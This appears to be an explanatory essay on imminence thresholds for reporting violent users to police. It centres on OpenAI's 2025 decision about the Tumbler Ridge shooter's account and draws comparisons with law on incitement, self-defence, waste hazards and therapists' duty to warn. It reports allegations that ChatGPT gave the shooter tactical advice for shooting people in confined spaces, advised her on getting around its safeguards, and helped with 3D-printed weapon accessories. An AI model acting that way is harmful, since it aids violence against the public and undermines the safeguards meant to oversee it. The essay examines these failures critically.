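# Imminence thresholds in AI misuse policy and slow-building harms

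## The Tumbler Ridge case and what an imminence threshold is

An imminence threshold is a rule that permits or requires an action only when the expected harm is about to happen. Courts and legislatures have long used such rules to decide, for example, when a person may strike first in self-defence. Some AI companies now use them to decide when to tell the police about a user who talks about violence. Critics argue that the rule fails for harms that take months to build, because the signs appear long before the harm is close. Whether they are right depends largely on which action the rule governs, since refusing to answer a user is a much smaller step than sending police to their home.

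The question became public in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had reviewed the conversations of the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar. It banned her account but decided not to tell the police.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's fullest account of its June 2025 decision is a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral, meaning a report to the police on the company's own initiative. OpenAI found that the user had broken its policies and banned the account that month, but it did not make a referral because it "did not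 identify credible and imminent planning". The company had also told reporters that the system flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and that the company had considered going to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI runs a system meant to catch banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

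On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself (The Canadian Press, 2026). The death toll varies between sources mostly because they count different people. Six covers only the victims at the school, eight includes her two relatives, and nine, which appears in one Futurism article, also includes the shooter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives a police figure of about 25 injured, while Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, gives 27. At least one outlet, The Standard, wrongly dates the attack to 12 February.

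OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days after the attack, according to a CBC report cited by Mother Jones (2026). British Columbia officials complain that the company met them on 11 February without mentioning that it had flagged the account earlier, and asked for an RCMP contact only the next day. That claim comes from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*, so it deserves some caution. The public learned of the June 2025 review around 20 February, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account. In her letter six days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria if it found the account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in April.

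### What reporters and plaintiffs allege

Much of what people believe about the case comes from outside OpenAI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. Some of them thought the messages were a sign of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to contact the police, but the leaders declined.

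Who declined to alert police, and why, is in dispute. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). The September plaintiffs say that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendation to alert police. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia sued separately on 21 September. Its allegation that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage.

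In the first round of suits, the families call OpenAI negligent for staying silent after it had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The word "planning" matters because OpenAI agrees that the account broke its rules on violence. The dispute is over whether the conversations amounted to planning and, if so, whether the plan was credible and imminent.

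Until September almost nobody outside the company could judge that, because the conversations were secret. On 24 September *Mother Jones* published what it presented as their contents, in an investigation by Mark Follman. (The Tyee, a Canadian news site, later carried Follman (2026), *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*.) The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarizes Follman as reporting that OpenAI closed one account after Van Rootselaar sought advice about mass killings at a famous shopping mall, and that ChatGPT then advised her, on a second account, about getting around its safeguards and gave her tactical information about shooting people in confined spaces. In Dupré's retelling, the conversations about mass murder went on for months. A further media report in November alleged that ChatGPT also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon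 accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

These detailed reports may well be accurate, but Follman did not disclose his sources, and OpenAI did not answer The Canadian Press's requests for comment. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The RCMP said that every company it had asked for data had complied, so investigators may hold records that the province lacks.

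Nobody can say with confidence that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said after the first disclosures that from the outside it looked as though OpenAI had had the chance to prevent it. Mother Jones was more doubtful in its April article. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them (the authorities say she used other guns in the attack). Doctors had committed her to hospital against her will. A referral would have added one more warning to the several already on file. It might still have mattered, since talk of mass killing is a different kind of warning from a fire and a drug episode.

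### Imminence, likelihood, severity, specificity and credibility

OpenAI's phrase "credible and imminent planning" combines several judgements, as does most of the argument about the case. An invented example helps to separate them.

A man tells a chatbot that on Friday night, two days from now, he will use petrol to burn down his former employer's warehouse, which will be empty. A reviewer at the company believes he means it and can do it. But the man has also mentioned that his brother is staying with him, and the brother has talked him out of such things before, so the reviewer puts the chance of a fire at about one in ten. Each row of the table changes only one of this case's five qualities.

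| Quality | What it measures | A change that affects only this quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminence | How soon the harm would come | The man names a Friday six months away, when his brother will be staying again |
| Likelihood | The chance that the harm happens at all | The brother goes home on Thursday, and the reviewer raises the chance to one in two |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Thirty people on a night shift will be inside |
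| Specificity | How far the man names a target, a means and a time | He writes only that a place that wronged him will be gone within days; the reviewer, who knows his history, expects the same fire |
| Credibility | Whether he seems to mean it and could carry it out | The message reads like a page from the crime novel he is writing, but the brother is away, so the chance stays at one in ten |

Credibility and likelihood are the two concepts people most often confuse. A threat is credible if it is sincere and feasible. The likelihood of harm also depends on what might prevent it, such as a brother who intervenes, a locked gate or a change of heart, so an entirely credible threat can still be unlikely to end in harm.

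A rule that allows a referral only for a credible and imminent threat would allow one in the original case, where there is a one-in-ten chance of a fire in an empty building. It would not allow one if the chance were one in two and thirty people would be inside, but the date was six months off. The complaint against imminence thresholds, in its simplest form, is that they can prevent a referral for a more likely and more dangerous threat because it is further away.

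The example slightly understates the case for the rule because it stipulates the chance of a fire. Real plans set six months ahead have more time to fall through, and a reviewer can usually predict next Friday better than next winter, so a close date is some evidence of likelihood. But a reviewer can estimate likelihood directly, using the date as one input among others. Under an imminence threshold, a distant date decides the matter alone, however high the other four qualities are.

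By these criteria, what Van Rootselaar had described before the June 2025 decision was extremely severe. It was also partly specific. If Follman's account is right, she had named a real place as a target, though not the school she later attacked, and no published account mentions a date. Employees seem to have disagreed about whether the threat was credible. The attack came eight months later, which is not imminent on any ordinary reading.

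The public record does not establish that OpenAI's imminence condition blocked the referral. Reviewers could have found no "credible and imminent planning" because they thought the threat was insincere, because they thought it was sincere but distant, or because they thought it was neither sincere nor close. The imminence condition was decisive only if they thought the threat was sincere but distant. O'Leary's letter suggests that the problem was partly one of specificity. She describes correcting for the fact that a user may never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT, and the revised criteria she describes still include a risk of imminent violence.

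It is unclear whether OpenAI's threshold required a plan to be both credible and imminent, or only one of the two. The Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the account's use did not show a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while O'Leary's letter uses "and". Read literally, "or" would allow a referral for any plan that reviewers found credible, even one a year away, so the rule would hardly be an imminence threshold. The most likely explanation is loose drafting in the press statement, and the letter to the minister is the more considered text. But OpenAI used both phrases within a week, so it may not have had a very exact rule in mind.

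### What a company can do, and what might trigger it

Telling the police is one of several things that an AI company can do about a worrying user:

- **Refuse.** The model declines the request. Nobody outside the conversation learns anything, and the user loses only an answer.
- **Answer more cautiously.** The model keeps talking but leaves out detail that could help with an attack, perhaps because of something the user wrote an hour or a month earlier.
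- **Warn or support the user.** The model points out the danger, tries to calm the person down or suggests a helpline. O'Leary promised the Canadian government more of this, with local services where ChatGPT knows the user's location.
- **Ban.** The company closes the account.
- **Tell a relative.** A parent, partner or other trusted person learns of the concern, which costs the user some privacy but keeps the state out of it.
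- **Tell the police.** Officers receive the user's identity and some of the conversations, and they may turn up at the user's home.
- **Tell a regulator.** The company reports an incident or a pattern of misuse to a public body. It can often do so without naming anyone.

There are good reasons for each of these to have its own trigger. A mistaken refusal does little harm and is easy to correct, so a company can refuse on weak suspicion. A wrongful police visit can frighten a family or lead to worse harm, so it makes sense to require more before calling the police. A company might require that the threat be imminent, or it might instead require that the threat be more credible or more severe.

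In 2025, OpenAI had separate thresholds for banning users and referring them to the police. It could ban a user for any breach of its usage policies, however far off any violence might be. A referral required an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to a policy summary that OpenAI published that August, quoted by Mother Jones. OpenAI did not refer users who were a danger only to themselves, citing privacy. People who say OpenAI's threshold was too high at Tumbler Ridge can therefore only mean the one for referrals, since the one for bans worked as written.

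The allegations about the chats concern refusal, which is a separate matter from when to call the police. If ChatGPT did give Van Rootselaar tactical advice, it failed to refuse. ChatGPT should decline to help plan a massacre whether the date is tomorrow or next year. The second account was a failure of enforcement, because OpenAI had decided to exclude her and did not manage to. Even a perfect referral rule would have fixed neither failure, and fixing both would still have left open whether anyone should have told the police.

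Banning a dangerous user now and waiting to refer them until an attack is imminent makes sense only if the company can still see what they do after the ban. A company that bans someone and tells nobody loses sight of them unless it can recognize them when they return. A specialist in threat assessment, the professional practice of judging whether someone is moving towards violence and managing the case, told Mother Jones that people often "work around an account ban and keep going". Any later sign that an attack was near would then appear on another service or in an account that the company had not connected with the first.

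### Slow-building harm

The term "slow-building harm" covers two rather different things, harm that someone prepares over weeks, months or years and harm that develops over a similar period. In both cases, signs are visible long before the harm occurs.

One kind of slow-building harm is a single person's long preparation for an attack. Tumbler Ridge appears to be a case of this. Mother Jones describes another from Finland, where a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN cited. Such cases involve an attacker and victims, and the attack does become imminent at some point, so they can in principle meet an imminence threshold. The difficulty is how much time remains when that happens.

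Sometimes almost no time remains to act once a threat becomes imminent. About three minutes before the shooting began, the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to make his gun ready to fire, according to chat logs that the television station WCTV obtained. The harm was imminent by then, but no police force could have used the information in time. In earlier conversations, he had expressed suicidal thoughts and asked what happens in court to school shooters and when the student union would be busiest. Any chance to stop him through his chats would have come from those earlier conversations.

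The intervention window is the period when a danger is visible to someone and can still be prevented. An imminence threshold works well only if this window stays open until shortly before the harm, as it may when a user announces an attack for the weekend. The window closes early if the person stops talking, moves to another account or already has everything they need. Someone also has to read the messages in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A person working in AI told Mother Jones that there is "probably no visibility" into violent talk on many business accounts.

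The other kind of slow-building harm accumulates across many people. Suppose a chatbot gives a million users slightly wrong advice about the dose of a common medicine, and a hundred of them are seriously harmed. Each conversation carried only a 0.01% risk, and a reviewer who read any one of them would probably see nothing to report. It's possible that no user meant any harm. Asking whether the harm is imminent doesn't help, because it is almost never imminent for a particular user but almost always imminent for someone among the million.

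The two kinds of slow-building harm also call for different responses. When one person prepares over a long period, the question is when to tell someone who could step in, such as a relative or the police. When harm accumulates across many users, there is no single person to report, so the company has to change what the model tells everybody or report the pattern to a regulator. The size of the total harm and the strength of the evidence are much better guides to these steps than when the next person will get hurt.

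## What "imminent" means in the law of speech, self-defence and environmental hazard

Lawyers use the word "imminent" in several senses. When an American court decides whether a state may punish a speaker, an imminent crime is one that is about to happen. In a case about whether a company must deal with its old waste, a danger can be imminent even if nobody will fall ill for twenty years. Most of this variation exists because the word limits a different action in each field, so a mistake about the future hurts different people. It can send a speaker to prison, get a man shot in his sleep, or make a company pay for a clean-up.

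### Speech

The American rule on incitement grew out of prosecutions during the First World War. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of defendants who had distributed pamphlets urging men to resist the draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether their words created "a clear and present danger" of harms that Congress had a right to prevent, and he called this "a question of proximity and degree".

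Holmes at first gave little weight to how close the harm was. A week later, he upheld the conviction of Eugene Debs, the socialist leader, because the natural and intended effect of his speech against the war would be to obstruct recruiting. He also upheld the conviction of Jacob Frohwerk, who had published articles criticizing the war, because the newspaper circulated "where a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame". Holmes set a stricter test later that year in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, where he wrote that only "the present danger of immediate evil", or an intent to bring it about, could justify limits on opinion.

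In 1951 the Court moved in the opposite direction when it upheld, in *Dennis v. United States*, the convictions of Communist leaders for conspiring to teach the violent overthrow of the government. The trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the defendants intended a revolution "as speedily as circumstances would permit", without specifying a date. The justices approved this instruction and asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech.

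That test is roughly severity multiplied by likelihood, regardless of timing. It could justify prison over a one-in-a-thousand chance of revolution decades away, but not over a one-in-two chance of a scuffle tonight. The Court thus once replaced an imminence condition with severity and likelihood for speech, with discouraging results. Justice William O. Douglas later wrote that *Dennis* had distorted Holmes's test "beyond recognition" and produced "an all-out political trial".

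Douglas was writing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the case that set the present rule. An Ohio court had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, under a 1919 law against advocating crime as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison. The evidence was largely film of a rally at a farm, to which Brandenburg had invited a Cincinnati television reporter. Twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. In his speech, Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". He gave no date for the revenge, only for a march on Congress on the Fourth of July.

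The Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the advocacy "is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The prosecution must therefore prove that the speaker meant to bring about a crime, that the crime was imminent and that it was likely to happen. A man who calls for an immediate riot in an empty street could not be punished under this rule, because nobody is likely to obey him. A popular speaker who urges a crowd to burn down the courthouse next year may well succeed, but he has not incited imminent action. The Court cited *Dennis* as consistent with the new rule and never overruled it. Justice Hugo Black wrote separately that the citation did not imply approval of "clear and present danger".

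Four years later the justices applied the timing condition to the case of Gregory Hess, who had been standing on a kerb in Bloomington, Indiana, while police cleared anti-war demonstrators from the street. He shouted that they would take the street "later", or possibly "again". FIRE's *Hess v. Indiana*, a summary by a free-speech organization, gives "later", while the Free Speech Center's *Hess v. Indiana* leaves both possible. The difference matters because "again" may mean in five minutes. The Court threw out his conviction for disorderly conduct. It held that at worst he had advocated "illegal action at some indefinite future time", and that he had not addressed any particular person or group. Three dissenting justices thought the Indiana courts could reasonably conclude that he wanted the crowd to act at once, but they accepted the rule.

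Hess did not name a time, unlike someone who tells a crowd in January to storm the city hall on 1 October. Neither Brandenburg v. Ohio nor Hess v. Indiana fixes how many hours or days count as imminent, but nine months would almost certainly be too long.

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic reason for the timing condition in 1927, when he wrote that the remedy for a bad idea is more speech as long as there is still time to expose it through discussion. This reason is much weaker once someone has moved from persuading people to preparing an attack. In *Brandenburg* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that abstract teaching about violence "is not the same as preparing a group for violent action". The Court has affirmed *Brandenburg* many times since, as the Free Speech Center notes, but at least one justice doubted that its timing condition suits every kind of speech. In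 2002, when the Court declined to hear the case of a man convicted for advising gang members, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, in a comment that set no precedent, that the condition makes sense for mere advocacy but not necessarily for speech that teaches.

*Brandenburg* also limits only the state. It does not require a newspaper or website to keep serving someone, and it does not stop a listener from telling the police what he heard.

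### Self-defence between people

Self-defence law allows one private person to kill another without a judge's prior approval, so courts have, unsurprisingly, read "imminent" strictly. The hardest cases are those in which the victim of long abuse kills the abuser during a lull.

Judy Norman shot her husband on 12 June 1985. For about twenty years he had beaten her, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her, and he had grown more violent in the two days before the shooting. Sheriff's deputies who came to the house advised her to file a complaint and said they could not arrest him without a warrant, but she was afraid he would kill her if she had him arrested. Less than an hour later she took an overdose. The next day she went to a mental health centre to discuss having him committed. When she told him, he said he would cut her throat first. She went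 to apply for welfare, but he followed her and made her come home. That night, while he was asleep, she fetched a pistol from her mother's house and shot him three times in the head.

A jury convicted Judy Norman of voluntary manslaughter for killing her husband, and the judge sentenced her to six years. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had not let the jury consider self-defence. In *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman* (1989), a majority of the Supreme Court of North Carolina restored the conviction. The majority used a law dictionary's definition of "imminent" danger as immediate danger that "must be instantly met" and that a person cannot guard against by calling for help or turning to the law. This definition sets one condition about time and another about alternatives. The majority found that neither was met, since the husband was asleep and Norman had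 "ample time and opportunity to resort to other means". A psychologist had testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable, but the majority answered that believing something is inevitable at some indefinite point is different from believing it is imminent.

They argued for keeping the requirement because it ensures that people kill only as a last resort and makes the prediction of an attack reliable enough to justify a death. Without it, they wrote, courts would have to excuse killings based on "mere subjective predictions of indefinite future assaults". They added that no earlier beating had come close to killing her.

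Justice Martin dissented, arguing that the meaning of "imminent" is not "bounded merely by measurable time". In his view, if a woman has no escape and no moment of safety, the next attack, which could be fatal, is imminent for her even while her husband sleeps.

Everybody accepted that the man was asleep, but they disagreed about whether Norman had alternatives to shooting him. She had no need to shoot if the police or the hospital could have protected her, but if they could not, waiting for him to wake up would only have lost her the one moment at which she could win. Martin seems to have the stronger argument on this point, given how many places Norman had tried in two days. But Norman had not filed charges, and she could still have sought to have her husband committed. Courts elsewhere have split on similar facts. A Pennsylvania court refused a self-defence instruction to a woman who had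 killed her sleeping husband, while a New Mexico court allowed the defence where the husband was lying awake on the bed.

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, instead requires that the defender's force be "immediately necessary" to protect against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The attack can therefore come later, as long as the need to act is immediate. According to the official comment, which Martin cited in a footnote, the defender "need not apprehend that [the unlawful force] will be immediately used".

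For example, a kidnapper locks a man in a cellar on Monday and tells him he will die on Sunday. On Thursday the kidnapper falls asleep within reach. If "imminent" means soon, the prisoner has to wait until Sunday, when he will probably lose. Under the Code he may use force on Thursday, provided he cannot escape or call for help and the whole week counts as one occasion.

That last condition means the Code would not have settled Norman's case, because the lawyers would have argued about where an occasion ends. The appeal court had described the husband's sleep as "a momentary hiatus in a continuous reign of terror", which treats the marriage's last days as a single occasion. The Supreme Court of North Carolina relied instead on an earlier case in which a man hid from an enemy all day, then went to the enemy's home and shot him. The court had called that a new confrontation.

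### Self-defence between states

International lawyers usually start from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His formula combines a short time with a lack of alternatives, as does the dictionary definition in Norman's case.

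When a terrorist group plans in secret, officials may not learn that an attack is near until it is too late to stop it. In 2005 Chatham House, a London research institute, published a restatement of the rules on self-defence. According to JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the restatement began with the *Caroline* and concluded that the right covers attacks by non-state groups. It treated an attack as imminent, and so allowed a state to use force, when any further delay would leave the state unable to avert it.

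The US government went further in the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), a draft white paper that leaked in February 2013. Two months before the draft's date, a drone strike in Yemen had killed two American citizens, Anwar al-Awlaki and Samir Khan. The department's lawyers concluded that the United States could lawfully kill a citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force under three conditions. A high-level official had to determine that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture had to be infeasible, and the strike had to comply with the law of war. They left open whether a strike might also be lawful in other circumstances.

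The lawyers then defined "imminent" broadly. They wrote that the government did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). They argued that dealing with al-Qaeda required "a broader concept of imminence" because some of its members were "continually plotting" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Memo sets rationale to kill al-Qaida-linked U.S. citizens abroad*, 2013). They also wanted officials to consider the window of opportunity for a strike, which is the same last-chance idea.

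According to The Express Tribune, the white paper also allowed an official to treat a man as an imminent threat if he had "recently" taken part in such activities and there was no evidence that he had given them up. This test has little to do with last chances and makes imminence something like a status. Once officials have placed a man in the category, he stays there until evidence appears that he has given up the activities, and they might never look for it.

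Dixon Osburn of the advocacy group Human Rights First objected that the government had redefined the word. Courthouse News reports that he said international law requires a specific threat in the near future, while the white paper does not require the threat to be specific or near. The department also opposed court review, arguing that judges would have to supervise "inherently predictive" decisions, according to ABA Journal's *A 'profoundly disturbing' memo?*. Amnesty International's *USA* (2013), a response to the leak, called instead for independent assessment of whether particular attacks were lawful. A loose definition of imminence is much more worrying when nobody outside the government can check how officials apply it.

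Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a more careful version in 2012. Under his principles for self-defence against non-state groups, imminence depends on all the relevant circumstances, including how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether the state will have another good opportunity to act with less harm to bystanders. Officials need not know where the attack will take place, but they need a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. Lawfare found some of the principles unclear, including one that counts a series of attacks in a concerted pattern as a single "armed attack". Other critics complained that Bethlehem had treated the legal opinions of powerful states as the law of all states.

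The complaint that all this empties the word is right about the white paper's presumption, under which a man could pose an "imminent" threat for years. It is less convincing against the last-chance test, which still requires a state to wait if it will have an equally good opportunity next month. But even an attack that would never have happened has a last moment at which someone could have prevented it, so the test is of little use without a separate judgement about likelihood. Bethlehem includes one. "Imminent" then becomes a name for an overall verdict, and nobody can tell from the word alone whether the verdict rested on timing, probability or scale.

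### Environmental hazard

In American waste law, "imminent" covers harms much further in the future. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The original Act of 1976 let only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sue on this ground, and only over waste that "is presenting" such a danger. Congress changed the phrase to "may present" in 1980 and gave citizens the right to sue in 1984.

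KFC Western found petroleum in the soil at its Los Angeles restaurant in 1988 and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later it sued the property's former owners for the money. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western Inc* (1996), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the company because the contaminated soil was already gone. They held that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens "to occur immediately". The threat must be "present now", although people may feel its impact only later.

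Appeal courts have built on that distinction between the endangerment and the harm. In *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* (2006), the First Circuit gave the example of a carcinogen released today that may cause cancer in twenty years. The threat is near-term even though the illness would not appear until much later.

The case concerned a chemical plant on the Penobscot River in Maine, which Mallinckrodt owned from 1967 to 1982. Over its life the plant put tons of mercury-laden waste into the river. The lower river's sediments contained five times as much mercury as those of a comparable river nearby. The plaintiffs' main expert, an aquatic biologist, thought serious harm "highly likely" but admitted that he had not yet done the research to establish it. Unadopted draft standards from the EPA and the state would have required no clean-up there.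 The judges nevertheless upheld the finding against Mallinckrodt, comparing the evidence to a great deal of smoke, which justified looking for a fire.

The First Circuit upheld a correspondingly modest order. Mallinckrodt had to pay for a study of whether the mercury was doing harm and what could be done about it, with laboratory analyses that would probably cost around $4 million. The company had pointed out that the same Act makes it a crime to put another person in "imminent danger of death", and argued that similar words should carry similar weight. The court disagreed because criminal statutes and civil statutes that remedy a hazard have different purposes, so similar words can mean different things in them.

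The Tenth Circuit's *Crandall v. City and County of Denver* (2010) shows the limits of this lenient reading. Two women sued over de-icing fluid that had leaked into a concourse basement at Denver airport and decomposed into hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. By the time of the trial, the airport had stopped spraying whole planes at the gates, and five rounds of air tests had found no gas. The women argued that the airport might resume the old practice. The judges agreed that harm "may be well in the future", but they also required a present endangerment, and there was none. For one to arise, someone would have to resume the spraying, and the airport's new safeguards would then have to fail.

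The Tenth Circuit contrasted this with buried waste that will eventually seep into drinking water. Nobody will fall ill for years, but the danger already exists because the harm will follow unless someone intervenes. The court also reviewed two of its earlier cases. In one, a railway company had watched tar-like waste move onto its land for years before acting, and the court held that the delay did not matter. In the other, Oklahoma failed to stop farmers from spreading poultry litter because it could not link the litter to the bacteria in its rivers. So a plaintiff can succeed even if the harm is distant, but not if its link to present conditions is speculative.

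A danger that depends on somebody's future decision is harder to prove than one that depends on seepage, but it can be proved. The judges presumed that they could have ordered Denver to stop if the evidence had shown both that the airport would probably resume the spraying after the trial and that the spraying would be dangerous.

### Four readings of one word

The cases leave four main readings of "imminent":

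| Reading | Question to answer | Where lawyers use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon in time | Will the harm happen within a short time? | *Brandenburg* and *Hess*; the majority in Norman's case |
| Last chance to act | If we wait, will it be too late to prevent the harm? | The Chatham House restatement; parts of the white paper and of Bethlehem's principles |
| Necessity | Is this action needed now, or would something milder do? | The Model Penal Code; much of the dissent in Norman's case |
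| Present risk of later harm | Does the situation today put people at risk, even if the harm comes much later? | *Meghrig* and the appeal-court cases on waste |

Last chance and necessity overlap, since a drastic act is rarely necessary while there is still time to wait. But a drastic act can be unnecessary even at the last chance. A householder who hears a burglar at the door may have only seconds to act, yet locking it could be enough.

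Suppose a man decides in January to shoot people at his old school's reunion dinner in October. He owns a rifle, has bought a ticket and has written out a plan. He tells his sister all of this, and she believes him, but nobody else knows. He will leave in two weeks to work on a cargo ship and will return the day before the dinner.

If "imminent" means soon, the attack is not imminent in January. It becomes imminent when the ship docks, which leaves one day. That might be enough if the police already know whom to look for, but under a rule that makes his sister wait until then, they do not. (*Brandenburg* would not protect his plan in any case, because he is not urging anyone else to do anything.)

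Under the last-chance reading, the answer is less certain. The next two weeks are the last good opportunity to question him and take the rifle before he disappears for most of the year, but the school could still prevent the shooting later by cancelling the dinner, or the police could by meeting the ship. Whether the threat counts as imminent depends on how reliable those later opportunities are, and they all depend on his sister speaking up eventually.

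Under the necessity reading, the answer depends on the action being considered. Killing him in January isn't necessary, because the police could take his rifle, but telling the police may well be, particularly if his sister has already tried to talk him out of it and his family can't take the rifle from him.

The attack is imminent in January if a present risk of later harm is enough. The man has a weapon, a target and a date, and if he carries on as he is, people will die in October. If he had only mused about the reunion, without a rifle or a ticket, the danger would have depended on a series of later decisions, and a court following *Crandall* would probably have called it speculative. Even with the rifle and the ticket, the comparison with buried waste is imperfect, because he can still change his mind.

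A rule based on present risk would therefore also catch some people who would never have attacked anyone. The judges in Maine could tolerate that kind of error because they were ordering a study. The nearest equivalent for this man is a conversation with someone trained to judge whether he means it, which requires much less evidence than an arrest.

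## When a confidant may or must warn

An AI company considering whether to refer a user to the police faces a decision that therapists and lawyers have faced for decades. Someone has said something alarming in private, and someone may die if the confidant says nothing. A permission to disclose protects the confidant from punishment for breaking a confidence. A duty to warn is a legal duty to alert a possible victim or the authorities to a danger posed by someone else, and victims or their families can sue a confidant who fails to do so. In the leading cases and statutes, the word "imminent" appears more often in permissions than in duties.

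### The duty in California

On 20 August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help in a letter. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and ordered no further action to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her on 27 October, shortly after her return and 68 days after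 he revealed his plan.

Her parents made these allegations, and the courts assumed they were true in order to decide whether the parents could sue at all. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that they could. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient "presents a serious danger of violence to another", the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

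The Tarasoff rule has no timing condition. The court called foreseeability the most important consideration in deciding whether a duty exists. If the therapists had been free to wait until the attack was close, they would have had no duty in August, when Tarasoff was on another continent. The danger would have become imminent only around her return, leaving very little time to act.

The duty depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. People ordinarily have no legal duty to control another adult or warn others about him, but courts make an exception for someone with a "special relationship" to the dangerous person or to the victim. The campus police had no such relationship, so the court upheld the dismissal of the claims against them, even though they had received Moore's warning and briefly held Poddar.

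The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession. A year earlier the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. A warning does not lock anybody up, so the court tolerated far more error and accepted the risk of unnecessary warnings for the sake of the lives they might save. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed only because these therapists had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill. He would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict violence.

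In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the duty, moving closer to Mosk's position. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty. *Ewing v Northridge* (2004), a California appeal ruling, describes the result as a general rule that therapists need not predict violence or warn of it, with one important exception for threats of this kind. The statute still sets no condition on how soon the threatened violence must be expected.

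A claim can fail because a threat was not specific enough, even when the harm was very close. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He did so within a day of his release. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child.

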